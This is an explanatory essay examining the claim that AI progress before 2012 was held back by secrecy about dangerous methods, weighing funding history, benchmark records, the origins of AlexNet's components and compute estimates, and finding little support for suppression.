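# Was AI research before 2012 held back by secrecy about dangerous methods?

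## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do tasks people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for much of that time the results fell well short of the promises. Interest peaked in the 1980s, when expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) attracted large amounts of public money and many new companies. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, an "AI winter" followed, in which funding and interest fell sharply. The field began to move much faster from about 2012.

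Most of that later speed came from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. A network learns the strengths of its connections, called weights, from examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers of units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a simple network, the perceptron, in 1958, so it is puzzling that the approach took half a century to become dominant. The usual explanations are slow computers, scarce data, thin funding and academic fashion. The suppression claim, which circulates more as a suggestion than as a worked-out theory, is that researchers did find powerful methods, judged them dangerous and kept quiet.

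### Three versions

It is easy to slide between the suppression claim and two weaker statements that resemble it:

- (a) AI seemed to stagnate before 2012 because researchers withheld methods they thought dangerous. This is the suppression claim itself.
- (b) Some researchers withheld some dangerous methods, but the field moved at much the same speed regardless.
- (c) AI has, or once had, a norm of keeping dangerous work secret.

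Version (b) could be true even if only one cautious person kept a method secret. Version (c) is about custom, and a field can have a custom of secrecy even when it has nothing worth hiding. Only version (a) would explain the history of AI, and it needs much more evidence than the others.

The most common mistake here is to infer past secrecy from present secrecy. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, decided to no longer publish all of its findings, because it worried that open publication could speed the arrival of a superintelligent machine that nobody could check. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first research organisation to take this step. This is decent evidence for (c) from 2018 onwards, but not for (a). If anything, it counts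 slightly against an older norm of secrecy, since MIRI was breaking with a tradition of openness. Secrecy might also appear late because people start hiding results once the results begin to work.

The suppression claim is about methods, so examples of companies guarding their trained models are weak evidence for it. A method is a technique or idea for building AI systems, which a researcher can describe in a paper. A trained model is the system that a method produces, in practice a large file of weights and the code to run it. A company can keep a trained model on its own servers even when the method for building one like it is public. Competitors with enough computers and data can then make their own, so hiding a model does not stall a field the way hiding a method might.

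### Four reasons why work stays unpublished

Even if a method went unpublished, danger may not have been the reason. There are at least four reasons for not publishing, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which one applied.

The suppression claim requires that researchers kept methods secret for safety reasons, and MIRI's decision is a clear example of that motive. Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that picks out shapes in aerial photographs can help a mapmaker or a bomber crew. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, a crime that was feasible long before anybody committed it. The post's advice on hazardous findings includes not sharing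 them, watching whether others are close to the same discovery, and destroying the work that led to them. It also warns against assuming that a fact is widely known just because anyone could look it up. This warning supports the suppression claim a little, since a researcher who took it seriously might withhold even an idea that looked obvious.

Commercial advantage is a more familiar reason for secrecy. A search company keeps its ranking formula to itself to protect its income from rivals who would copy it. In AI, safety and commercial motives can overlap, because some people think the rivalry itself is the danger. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes its writer's earlier belief that openness about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work) would feed a race, and that somebody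 who cut corners on safety would win it. The writer now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. A laboratory that kept quiet because it held the earlier view would have had a safety reason for a silence that also suited its business.

O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, uses declassified files to reconstruct a good example of state secrecy in early AI. By 1963 the photo-interpretation centre of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had far more spy-plane and satellite film than its staff could study. Its director asked his head of research whether Rosenblatt's perceptron was worth supporting, and for about four years the centre secretly tried to turn it into a tool for finding objects in photographs. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, also describes the CIA's perceptron tests. The agency hid its own interest and trials,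 but the method had been in print since 1958, and *The New York Times* had reported on it.

The perceptron's later history also illustrates the fourth reason, neglect or rejection. The centre dropped the device in 1966. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, prominent researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then published a book on a mathematical limit of single-layer perceptrons, and O'Connor holds the book responsible for a collapse in research and funding that lasted many years. He may overstate its effect, since by his own account the perceptron also lacked fast enough processors, enough images to learn from and enough storage. From a distance, this case looks the most like suppression, because a promising method disappeared from view for a long time and later succeeded, but Rosenblatt's paper was available in libraries throughout.

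### The nearest statements of the claim

Nobody seems to have defended version (a) at length, with a named method, a person who found it and some reason to think it would have worked. There are only scattered related ideas, most of them on internet forums.

The most relevant exchange from before 2012 took place on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. In 2010 a member posted *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, which began from the observation that AI had turned out to be much harder than people first thought. The writer blamed a faulty philosophy of science, not secrecy, and promised a series of posts on how to make AI an empirical discipline.

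One reader asked whether the writer had considered "friendliness", the site's word for building AI that behaves as people would want. The reader recalled that Anna Salamon had once described the task of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, as discovering differential equations before anyone else discovered algebra. Differential equations stood for AI that reliably follows its makers' rules, which is much harder to build than AI that is merely clever enough to be dangerous, the algebra of the analogy. The reader said that if the writer's ideas were any good, publishing them would teach the world algebra, and added that nobody would blame the writer for abandoning the series.

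Someone else asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether the suggestion was really to keep the work private. A commenter replied that this seemed sensible, and asked whether anyone truly believed that the Institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and other responsible AGI researchers had published all their insights. The commenter then described what has since been called controlled dissemination, in which a careful group would share its ideas with a newcomer only after a long probation and a commitment to stay for life. The closest precedent offered was the great powers' effort, during and after the Second World War, to restrict the spread of technical knowledge, including the American rule that makers of high-end computers needed permission to export to the Soviet Union and its allies. Another participant thought that even a 0.1% chance of a "hard takeoff" (an AI improving itself too fast for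 people to respond) was reason enough not to discuss publicly how to build an AI.

The main objection was that this amounted to security through obscurity, a computer security term for relying on a secret design instead of one that outsiders have tested. The objector pointed out that such a group has to hope both that its hidden work is on the right track and that nobody else stumbles on the same idea. The commenter replied that well-tested practices are better where they exist, but that none existed for this problem.

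The exchange is weak evidence of hidden methods. The commenter said they were not an AGI researcher, and the Institute had turned down their application for a visiting fellowship and their offer of unpaid work, so their question about unpublished insights was based on an outsider's guess. Another participant guessed that the Institute's people "hadn't gotten far enough to have anything worth keeping secret", but admitted having very little evidence for this. The appeal for restraint also seems to have had little effect, since further posts on the proposal, under the name "compression rate method", appeared before the end of May.

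A year later, another LessWrong member took up secrecy again in *Self-improving AGI* (2011). The writer expected the public to turn hostile, perhaps violent, once they took AGI seriously, and favoured a "semi-covert" international project that would describe its system as roughly human-level. The writer also thought that open talk was harmless for the time being and that the time to reconsider might come in a decade or so. A critic replied that code gets safer when more people inspect it, and that teams working in secret could not warn one another about designs that only look benign. The writer largely accepted both points, and complained that the essay's score hovered just above zero. If the field had an established norm of secrecy by 2011, it is odd that a proposal for one had to be argued from scratch and was poorly received by about the most sympathetic audience available.

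The reasoning behind (a) appears in full in one place, Yudkowsky's fiction about an imaginary world named dath ilan. He has written about this world for years, and *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the relevant passages. In one of them, an April Fools' Day "confession", the narrator claims to have come from dath ilan and works out after the fact what its leaders must have been doing. Progress in computing there had stalled about ten years before he left. Nobody talked about advanced machine intelligence, although the leaders surely had the imagination to think of it, and he finds that "the silence is conspicuous in retrospect". He infers suppression from the slow progress and the silence, and (a) rests on the same inference about Earth. Yudkowsky, however, uses Earth as the contrast, the place where computing advanced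 quickly. In his story, suppression involves a secret meeting of the legislature, electronic surveillance on a scale nobody had considered before, and a plan for about a fifth of the world's cleverest people to pretend to burn out or retire while they work on a hidden project.

More recent posts apply the suspicion to the present. *AGI Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies Enrico Fermi's question about where all the aliens are to AGIs, given how powerful computers have become. Its five candidate answers include that AGIs are hiding, that something is preventing them, that nobody has programmed one yet, and that computers are still too weak. *Risk spectrum for undisclosed AGI development and deployment* describes hypothetical skilled groups with rare data and government-scale computing power that stay hidden until they choose to appear. Neither idea is much help in understanding the decades before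 2012, when nobody had access to such concentrated computing power.

### What the suppression claim requires

A careful defender of (a) could make a better case than these. Some people did foresee danger, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in *Wired* in 2000 that such research might destroy civilisation. A few, apparently including the Singularity Institute, did keep ideas back. Successful secrecy also leaves little record, so scant evidence is roughly what we should expect. The CIA's perceptron project lends this some support, since O'Connor wrote in 2022 that nobody had previously published any record of it.

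All of that fits (b) just as comfortably, though. To get from (b) to (a), four further things have to be true together:

1. There was a real slowdown. AI before 2012 has to have advanced more slowly than it otherwise would have, and not merely more slowly than its promoters had promised.
2. Somebody had a hidden method that worked. It has to have worked on the computers and data of its day, or at least shown enough there for its discoverer to recognise its power.
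3. The people who found it saw its danger. Worry among bystanders is not enough, and leading researchers were not obviously worried: a participant in the 2010 LessWrong exchange quoted a panel of experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, which was sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control.
4. The silence held. Everyone who found the method, in whatever country and for whatever employer, has to have kept it back for long enough to slow the whole field.

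## Did AI research really stagnate before 2012?

The suppression claim can be true only if AI research really slowed down. "Stagnation" can mean that funding and interest declined sharply, that programs stopped improving on measured tasks, or that the field seemed to get no closer to general intelligence. One of these often happens without the others. Chess programs, for example, improved at about the same pace through the worst years for AI funding.

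### Money and interest

The standard history describes two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another starting in the late 1980s. The first supposedly began in Britain, where the Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, then the country's most important AI centre. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and studies of how brains work, but he opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

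In the United States, AI depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work that did not directly serve military needs, and the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA. Congress was reacting to Vietnam-era fears about military power over university research, not to anything AI researchers had found. Machine translation had already lost its American funding after a government-sponsored panel, ALPAC, published a damning report on its progress in 1966. AI was unusually vulnerable to such decisions because it relied on a few well-connected laboratories with expensive computers and had little to sell.

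It is doubtful that any of this amounted to an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. According to Communications of the ACM, the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Joining a society is cheap, so the membership figures are better evidence of interest than of research funding, but they make a general collapse in the 1970s hard to believe.

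The second winter is much harder to dispute. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* traces the public money behind the expert-system boom largely to fear that Japan would overtake American computing. The computer maker DEC claimed that XCON, a program that turned customers' orders into manufacturing configurations, and a related system together saved it more than $40 million a year. But companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain their expert systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, which few other companies could afford. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, a popular AI programming language. The market for these machines collapsed from about 1987, as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up.

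DARPA pulled back at around the same time. It had started a large programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983, assuming that existing AI techniques would be ready for military use once hardware improved. The programme's speech recognition work went well, but most of the rest disappointed, and at the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. At a conference in 1984, Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had described nearly this whole sequence as an unlikely worst case.

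Combined attendance at AI conferences, a rough measure of the field's size, fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. By then attendees had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. By 2010, the rate of references to "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of English books had dropped to less than a third of its peak and was still falling. Between 1995 and 2010, no Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, went to work in AI.

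This slump may have been largely American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. That growth counts against the suppression claim, because a worldwide agreement to hold back dangerous methods should have limited Korean research output too, unless Korean researchers were publishing only harmless work.

However, the funding record doesn't settle whether secrecy held the field back, and the research results are a better test. Sponsors leave when results disappoint, and a defender of the claim could say the results disappointed because somebody was hiding the best methods.

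### Steady gains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), published by MIRI, surveyed measured progress up to the end of the period. Grace collected competition results, ratings and benchmark records for logic solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning problems and machine learning. Where she could, she estimated how much of the progress came from faster hardware and credited the rest to better algorithms.

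In these areas, algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Some official claims were higher. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the American president's science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. Grace acknowledges that even her own figures may be too high, because people tend to keep and publicise records where progress is fast. She therefore trusts competitions more, since they are planned before anyone knows the results.

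Satisfiability solvers improved steadily. These programs look for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at once, a problem that comes up in checking chip designs. In competitions held between 2007 and 2011, their performance improved by around 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. One researcher reported a much larger gain on a single problem, which took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. However, he had chosen his examples to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used. The evidence is cleaner for CPLEX, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems. Its developers tested versions released between 1991 and 2007, apparently all on the same hardware, and found that speed roughly doubled every year.

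Chess programs gained about fifty Elo points a year for four decades. (On the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, a 100-point lead gives the stronger side an expected score of nearly two-thirds.) Progress was steady from 1985 to 2007, a period that includes most of the second AI winter and the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Grace estimates that better hardware accounted for about half of the improvement.

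Go was harder for computers, and progress was less steady. Programs in the Ing Challenge played against strong young humans and received a head start measured in stones. The smallest head start a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not change over another three-year period. Over three decades, programs still improved by an average of about one stone a year. From 2006 Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a move by playing out many partly random games from the resulting position. Zen, one of the best programs of the time, then improved by almost one dan a year (a dan is a grade for strong players) on a public Go server.

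Other successes were easier for outsiders to see. Several driverless vehicles finished DARPA's desert race in 2005. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which DARPA had funded before abandoning its own vehicle, had laid some of the groundwork for such machines. In 2011, after about six years of development, IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Watson searched millions of documents for phrases that statistically resembled the clue.

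The chess data also give some reason to doubt that one group's secrecy would have stalled everyone else. Grace found no general acceleration that she could attribute to open-source programs. The ratings rose steadily for decades, jumped once in 2008, and then barely rose at all. Robert Houdart, who wrote the top-rated program of 2013, did credit much of its strength to ideas from open-source programs, which suggests that withholding code would slow progress. His testimony deserves some weight, and chess is only one game.

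### Plateaus

Speech recognition is the best-documented plateau. Researchers score it by word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. DARPA funded a series of increasingly hard tests, starting with a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar, then newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, and finally telephone conversations. In the summer of 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, programs made errors on less than 5% of words in read speech but on more than 45% in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Programs were improving quickly on broadcast news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year.

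*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives a short history of results on telephone conversations. The table adds a later figure from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016).

| Year | Word error rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Older statistical methods |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University, older statistical methods |
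| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM, older statistical methods |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM, neural networks |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft, neural networks |

These figures come from different evaluations, so small differences between rows mean little. The recent ones may also be too favorable. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) points out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the standard Switchboard test also appear in the training data.

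The technology writer Robert Fortner drew attention to the plateau in a May 2010 blog post that declared speech recognition dead. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* quotes his claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", after which the funding stopped. Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010) puts the plateau at 80% accuracy, compared with about 98% for people. An industry reply in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the post poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly to the moon.

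Fortner had the level about right but the date wrong. The error rate was 19.3% in 2000, or roughly 80% accuracy, and errors fell by another fifth by 2004. Progress flattened after that. Saon and colleagues call 2004 the height of the older methods, and the next advance they describe is the arrival of deep neural networks, which they date to 2011. Part of this gap reflects a lack of measurement. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the official tests by the American standards institute, lists telephone speech up to October 2004 and only recorded meetings from 2005 onwards, so later progress on telephone speech was harder to see.

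The setback was also fairly small. If errors had kept falling at the average rate of 2000 to 2004, the error rate would have been about 7.9% in 2015, when IBM's system reached 8.0%. The trend is limited evidence because it is drawn through two points from different tests, but it suggests a delay of some years that researchers later made up, which is a much smaller setback than the suppression claim requires.

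Computer vision had a shorter period of slow progress. PASCAL VOC was an annual contest in which programs had to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Grace notes that progress was slow in 2011 on the detection task, in which programs had to locate each object in the picture, and that some results got worse. The contest only started in 2004, so its results cannot show a stagnation lasting decades.

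Progress on language tasks slowed over a longer period. The accuracy of programs that parse sentences (work out their grammatical structure) rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. These figures come from different tests, and some of the slowing is an effect of the scale, because a program at 90% can gain at most ten more points. Grace makes the general point that progress which is slowing on one measure is always speeding up on some other. For example, cutting the error from 10% to 5% adds only five points of accuracy, but a user would notice half as many mistakes.

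The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, thought that most vision and language software tended to "plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". In the pattern he described, a trivial rule does surprisingly well at first. For example, guessing that a pronoun refers to the most recent suitable noun is right about 75 or 80% of the time. Some moderately clever ideas then bring a clear improvement, and large amounts of data and statistical tuning add somewhat more. After that, each further percentage point is very hard to gain. His example was information extraction, which means pulling facts out of news stories. One student's program managed about 40% accuracy in 1979, and the best systems some 35 years later were in the mid-60s, though Davis warned that the two figures are not comparable.

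Speech researchers met a similar limit. In two studies of broadcast news, the error rate fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by the same factor. Roger Moore, a speech researcher, extrapolated from such results in 2003 and found that a program would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to make no errors at all. Anyone could read these calculations at the time, and they explain a plateau without assuming that anyone hid a method. They don't show whether a better method would have got more out of the same recordings, and we now know that one did for speech. Xiong and colleagues say that the basic structures of their neural networks had been "well known for a long period" before those structures came to dominate speech recognition.

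### General intelligence

The third kind of stagnation is the hardest to measure. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human job in an organisation. AI fell far short of that, but there is a technical reason to think the forecast was unreasonable. Researchers found that many of the central problems in planning, reasoning and learning were NP-complete or worse, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time becoming impractically long as the problem grows. They had to settle for methods that worked in some cases and failed in others.

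Many people turned to narrower problems instead. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained, in a passage that Communications of the ACM quotes, that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." Brooks thought the traditional approach had run out of steam, and he championed his own alternative, simple robots that would become intelligent by interacting with the physical world. That he complained in print and promoted another approach is evidence against suppression, which someone might suspect from the silence, much as Yudkowsky's narrator does in the dath ilan story.

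Others pursued general intelligence openly throughout. From 1983 Doug Lenat led Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it never achieved what he hoped.

AI research seemed to stagnate before 2012 partly because much of it went by other names, so a member of the public looking for "artificial intelligence" in 2005 could easily have missed most of it. IBM did not regard its speech recognition group as doing AI. Companies that still used expert systems started calling them "business logic", and neural network researchers generally preferred the term "machine learning". Meanwhile, neural networks from Bell Labs went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996,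 and by the end of the 1990s people could dictate to a home computer.

### What is left to explain

AI funding did slump from the late 1980s until about 2010, at least in the United States and Britain, but the slump has well-documented commercial and political causes. Researchers also failed to reach general intelligence, though nobody has shown that it was reachable on the computers of the time. If suppression explains any of the stagnation, the most likely candidates are the plateaus in measured results: telephone speech recognition from about 2004 to 2011, object detection for a year or two around 2011, and some language tasks for longer. These plateaus were all in perception or language, while game-playing programs and logic solvers kept improving.

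Anyone claiming that secrecy held back AI research would therefore have to identify a method that someone deliberately withheld and that could have made machines better at seeing, listening and reading in the 2000s. The obvious candidate is the neural network, which most AI researchers had neglected for decades before one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

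## What changed in 2012, and had any of it been hidden?

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 is now called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "leopard" or "container ship". A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of test photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

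The runner-up relied on visual features designed by hand, whereas AlexNet learned its own. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote in *Nature* that the result almost halved the error rate and led computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning rapidly. "Almost halved" is slightly generous for a cut of 42%, and Hinton was describing his own work. However, the organisers scored every entry against answers they had withheld from entrants, so the margin doesn't depend on his account.

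We can test the suppression claim fairly precisely by checking whether anyone had kept any of AlexNet's components secret.

### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet is a convolutional network, meaning it slides small filters across a picture. Each filter is a grid of weights, 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer, that responds strongly wherever a patch of the picture resembles a particular pattern, such as an edge at some angle. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the network has far fewer weights to learn than if every unit had its own connection to every pixel. Later layers combine these responses into more complicated patterns. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

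Training started from random weights. The program took 128 labelled photographs at a time, computed the network's guesses and measured how wrong they were. It then had to work out how to change each of the 60 million weights. This is easy for the last layer, because the label gives the right answer there, but nobody supplies right answers for the layers in between. Backpropagation solves the problem by passing errors backwards through the network. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, sets out the version that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986. Each unit *j* in a middle layer receives an error signal:

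δⱼ = f′(xⱼ) × Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

The sum runs over the units *k* in the next layer, and wₖⱼ is the weight, or strength, of the connection from *j* to *k*. The total input to unit *j* is xⱼ, and f′ is the slope of the function that turns a unit's input into its output. A unit's error therefore depends on the errors of the units it feeds, and more heavily on those it feeds through stronger connections. The program then changes the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* by η × δⱼ × oᵢ, where oᵢ is the output of unit *i* and η is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

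Networks in the 1980s typically used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope, in its standard form, never exceeds a quarter. So an error signal passing back through seven such layers can shrink by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, ignoring the effect of the weights. AlexNet used rectified linear units instead. These output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so their slope is one whenever they are active. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network reached a given accuracy on the training pictures six times faster with rectified linear units than with a close relative of the sigmoid.

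With 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training photographs, the network could easily have memorised its examples without learning anything general. One way to prevent this was to train it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which effectively enlarged the collection. Another was dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others being active.

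Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the network, so he split it across both. Training took five to six days. The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven such networks, while a single one had an error rate of about 18%. Krizhevsky and colleagues released their code and wrote that their results would probably improve if people simply waited for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. Someone trying to keep a dangerous method secret would be unlikely to publish that advice.

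### Where the ingredients came from

Nearly all the ingredients had been in print for years.

| Ingredient | First open publication | Later landmarks | Any sign of withholding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa, master's thesis, Helsinki, 1970 | Paul Werbos, doctoral thesis, Harvard, 1974; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Nature*, 1986 | No, but few people noticed the early versions |
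| Convolutional networks | Kunihiko Fukushima, *Biological Cybernetics*, 1980 | Yann LeCun and others, *Neural Computation*, 1989, who trained them with backpropagation | No |
| Rectified linear units | Fukushima, an IEEE journal, 1969 | Vinod Nair and Hinton, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2010 | No |
| Training on graphics processors | Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, *Pattern Recognition*, 2004 | Kumar Chellapilla and others, a handwriting workshop, 2006; Dan Cireșan and others, 2010 and 2011 | Not the method; chip makers guard their designs for commercial reasons |
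| ImageNet | Jia Deng and others, a computer vision conference, 2009 | Annual contest from 2010 | Only the contest's test answers, to prevent cheating |
| Dropout | Hinton and others, online preprint, July 2012 | Journal version, 2014 | No; the preprint came out about three months before the contest result |

Some of these dates are debatable. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and convolutional networks to 1982. Sources disagree partly because some count a general mathematical technique while others count only its use in neural networks, and partly because some cite later versions of the same work. The disagreement doesn't affect the suppression claim, since every candidate date refers to an open publication.

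Of the ingredients, backpropagation came closest to having been hidden. Rumelhart told Olazaran in an interview that Werbos's work of the mid-1970s "had been totally hidden as far as I know". The work was overlooked rather than suppressed. Werbos had put the technique in his thesis, and during the 1970s and early 1980s he suggested using it in multilayer networks, but he had trouble getting people to listen. By the mid-1980s, David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France had developed similar techniques, apparently without knowing of Rumelhart's work or each other's.

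Technical obstacles, rather than secrecy, help explain why this took until the 1980s. Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962 and had the right intuition, but he lacked a mathematical theory for it. One obstacle was that his units switched abruptly from off to on. Such a step is flat everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope, so the formula above gives the program no useful information. Rumelhart's group replaced the step with the smooth sigmoid. Terrence Sejnowski, who built the first important application of backpropagation, told Olazaran that the two functions looked very similar but that the mathematical difference was "like night to day". Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks in the 1960s, wrote in 1990 that the idea had never occurred to researchers of that decade because they worked almost exclusively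 with abrupt units. This is a little unfair to Rosenblatt, but Widrow's testimony that he and his colleagues missed the idea carries some weight, because he would have gained by claiming to have known it all along.

The later argument over credit is also evidence against secrecy. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complains that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton failed to cite Oh and Jung, who first ran neural networks on graphics processors, and overlooked the pioneer of max-pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the strongest response in each small area of an image. The "conspiracy" in the title is about citations. Schmidhuber has his own laboratory's work to promote, but his complaint makes sense only if the neglected work had been published.

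The people who believed in neural networks promoted them openly. In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (2010), published two years before AlexNet, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet presented convolutional networks as a way to learn visual features automatically. In 2012 LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford ran a summer school on deep learning at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, according to IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012). Hinton's website, *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications*, offers free copies of his papers, including the journal article on dropout.

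### Fifty years on a desktop

If the main ideas were available by 1989, why did nobody build AlexNet in the 1990s? Some arithmetic gives most of the answer. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran through their 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which makes 108 million showings. Each showing takes roughly 4.5 billion arithmetic operations, including the backward pass, so the training compute comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A desktop computer in 1998 could do perhaps 3 × 10⁸ operations a second:

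5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (3 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 53 years

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the computer runs at full speed and never waits for its memory. It also covers only one training run, and researchers usually need many to find settings that work.

A university laboratory could have shared the work among many desktops, although the networks of the time would have slowed them down. A more serious objection is that some people had much faster machines. ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the American nuclear weapons programme ran at Sandia National Laboratories, reached about 10¹² operations a second in the late 1990s. At that speed, training AlexNet would take about six days. So AlexNet was out of reach in 1998 for nearly everyone who worked on neural networks, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out entirely. The owners of ASCI Red would also have needed something like ImageNet,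 which appeared in 2009. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the labelled image collections that most researchers had used until then held tens of thousands of pictures. For the suppression claim to be true of a weapons laboratory, the laboratory would also have had to label a million photographs in secret, and there is no sign that any did.

Better methods would have reduced the computing needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. Somebody who had those methods and the photographs in 1998 could have trained a network that accurate on a single desktop in about fourteen months. This calculation is probably the most favourable to the suppression claim, since it suggests that ideas alone could have put the result within reach. But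 researchers found the improvements by experimenting for seven years after AlexNet, on machines thousands of times faster than a 1998 desktop.

The amount of compute researchers used shows the same pattern. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. The older trend is less certain because it rests on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, and the plausible range for its doubling time is 17 to 29 months. By the end of the pre-2010 period, the trend line had reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. AlexNet used about 2,500 times as much. Growth has stayed fast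 since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about five times a year for the models that use the most compute.

If desktops had kept improving at the pre-2010 rate, the 53-year job would have taken a week by about 2018. Graphics processors made that possible several years sooner because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once, as neural networks require.

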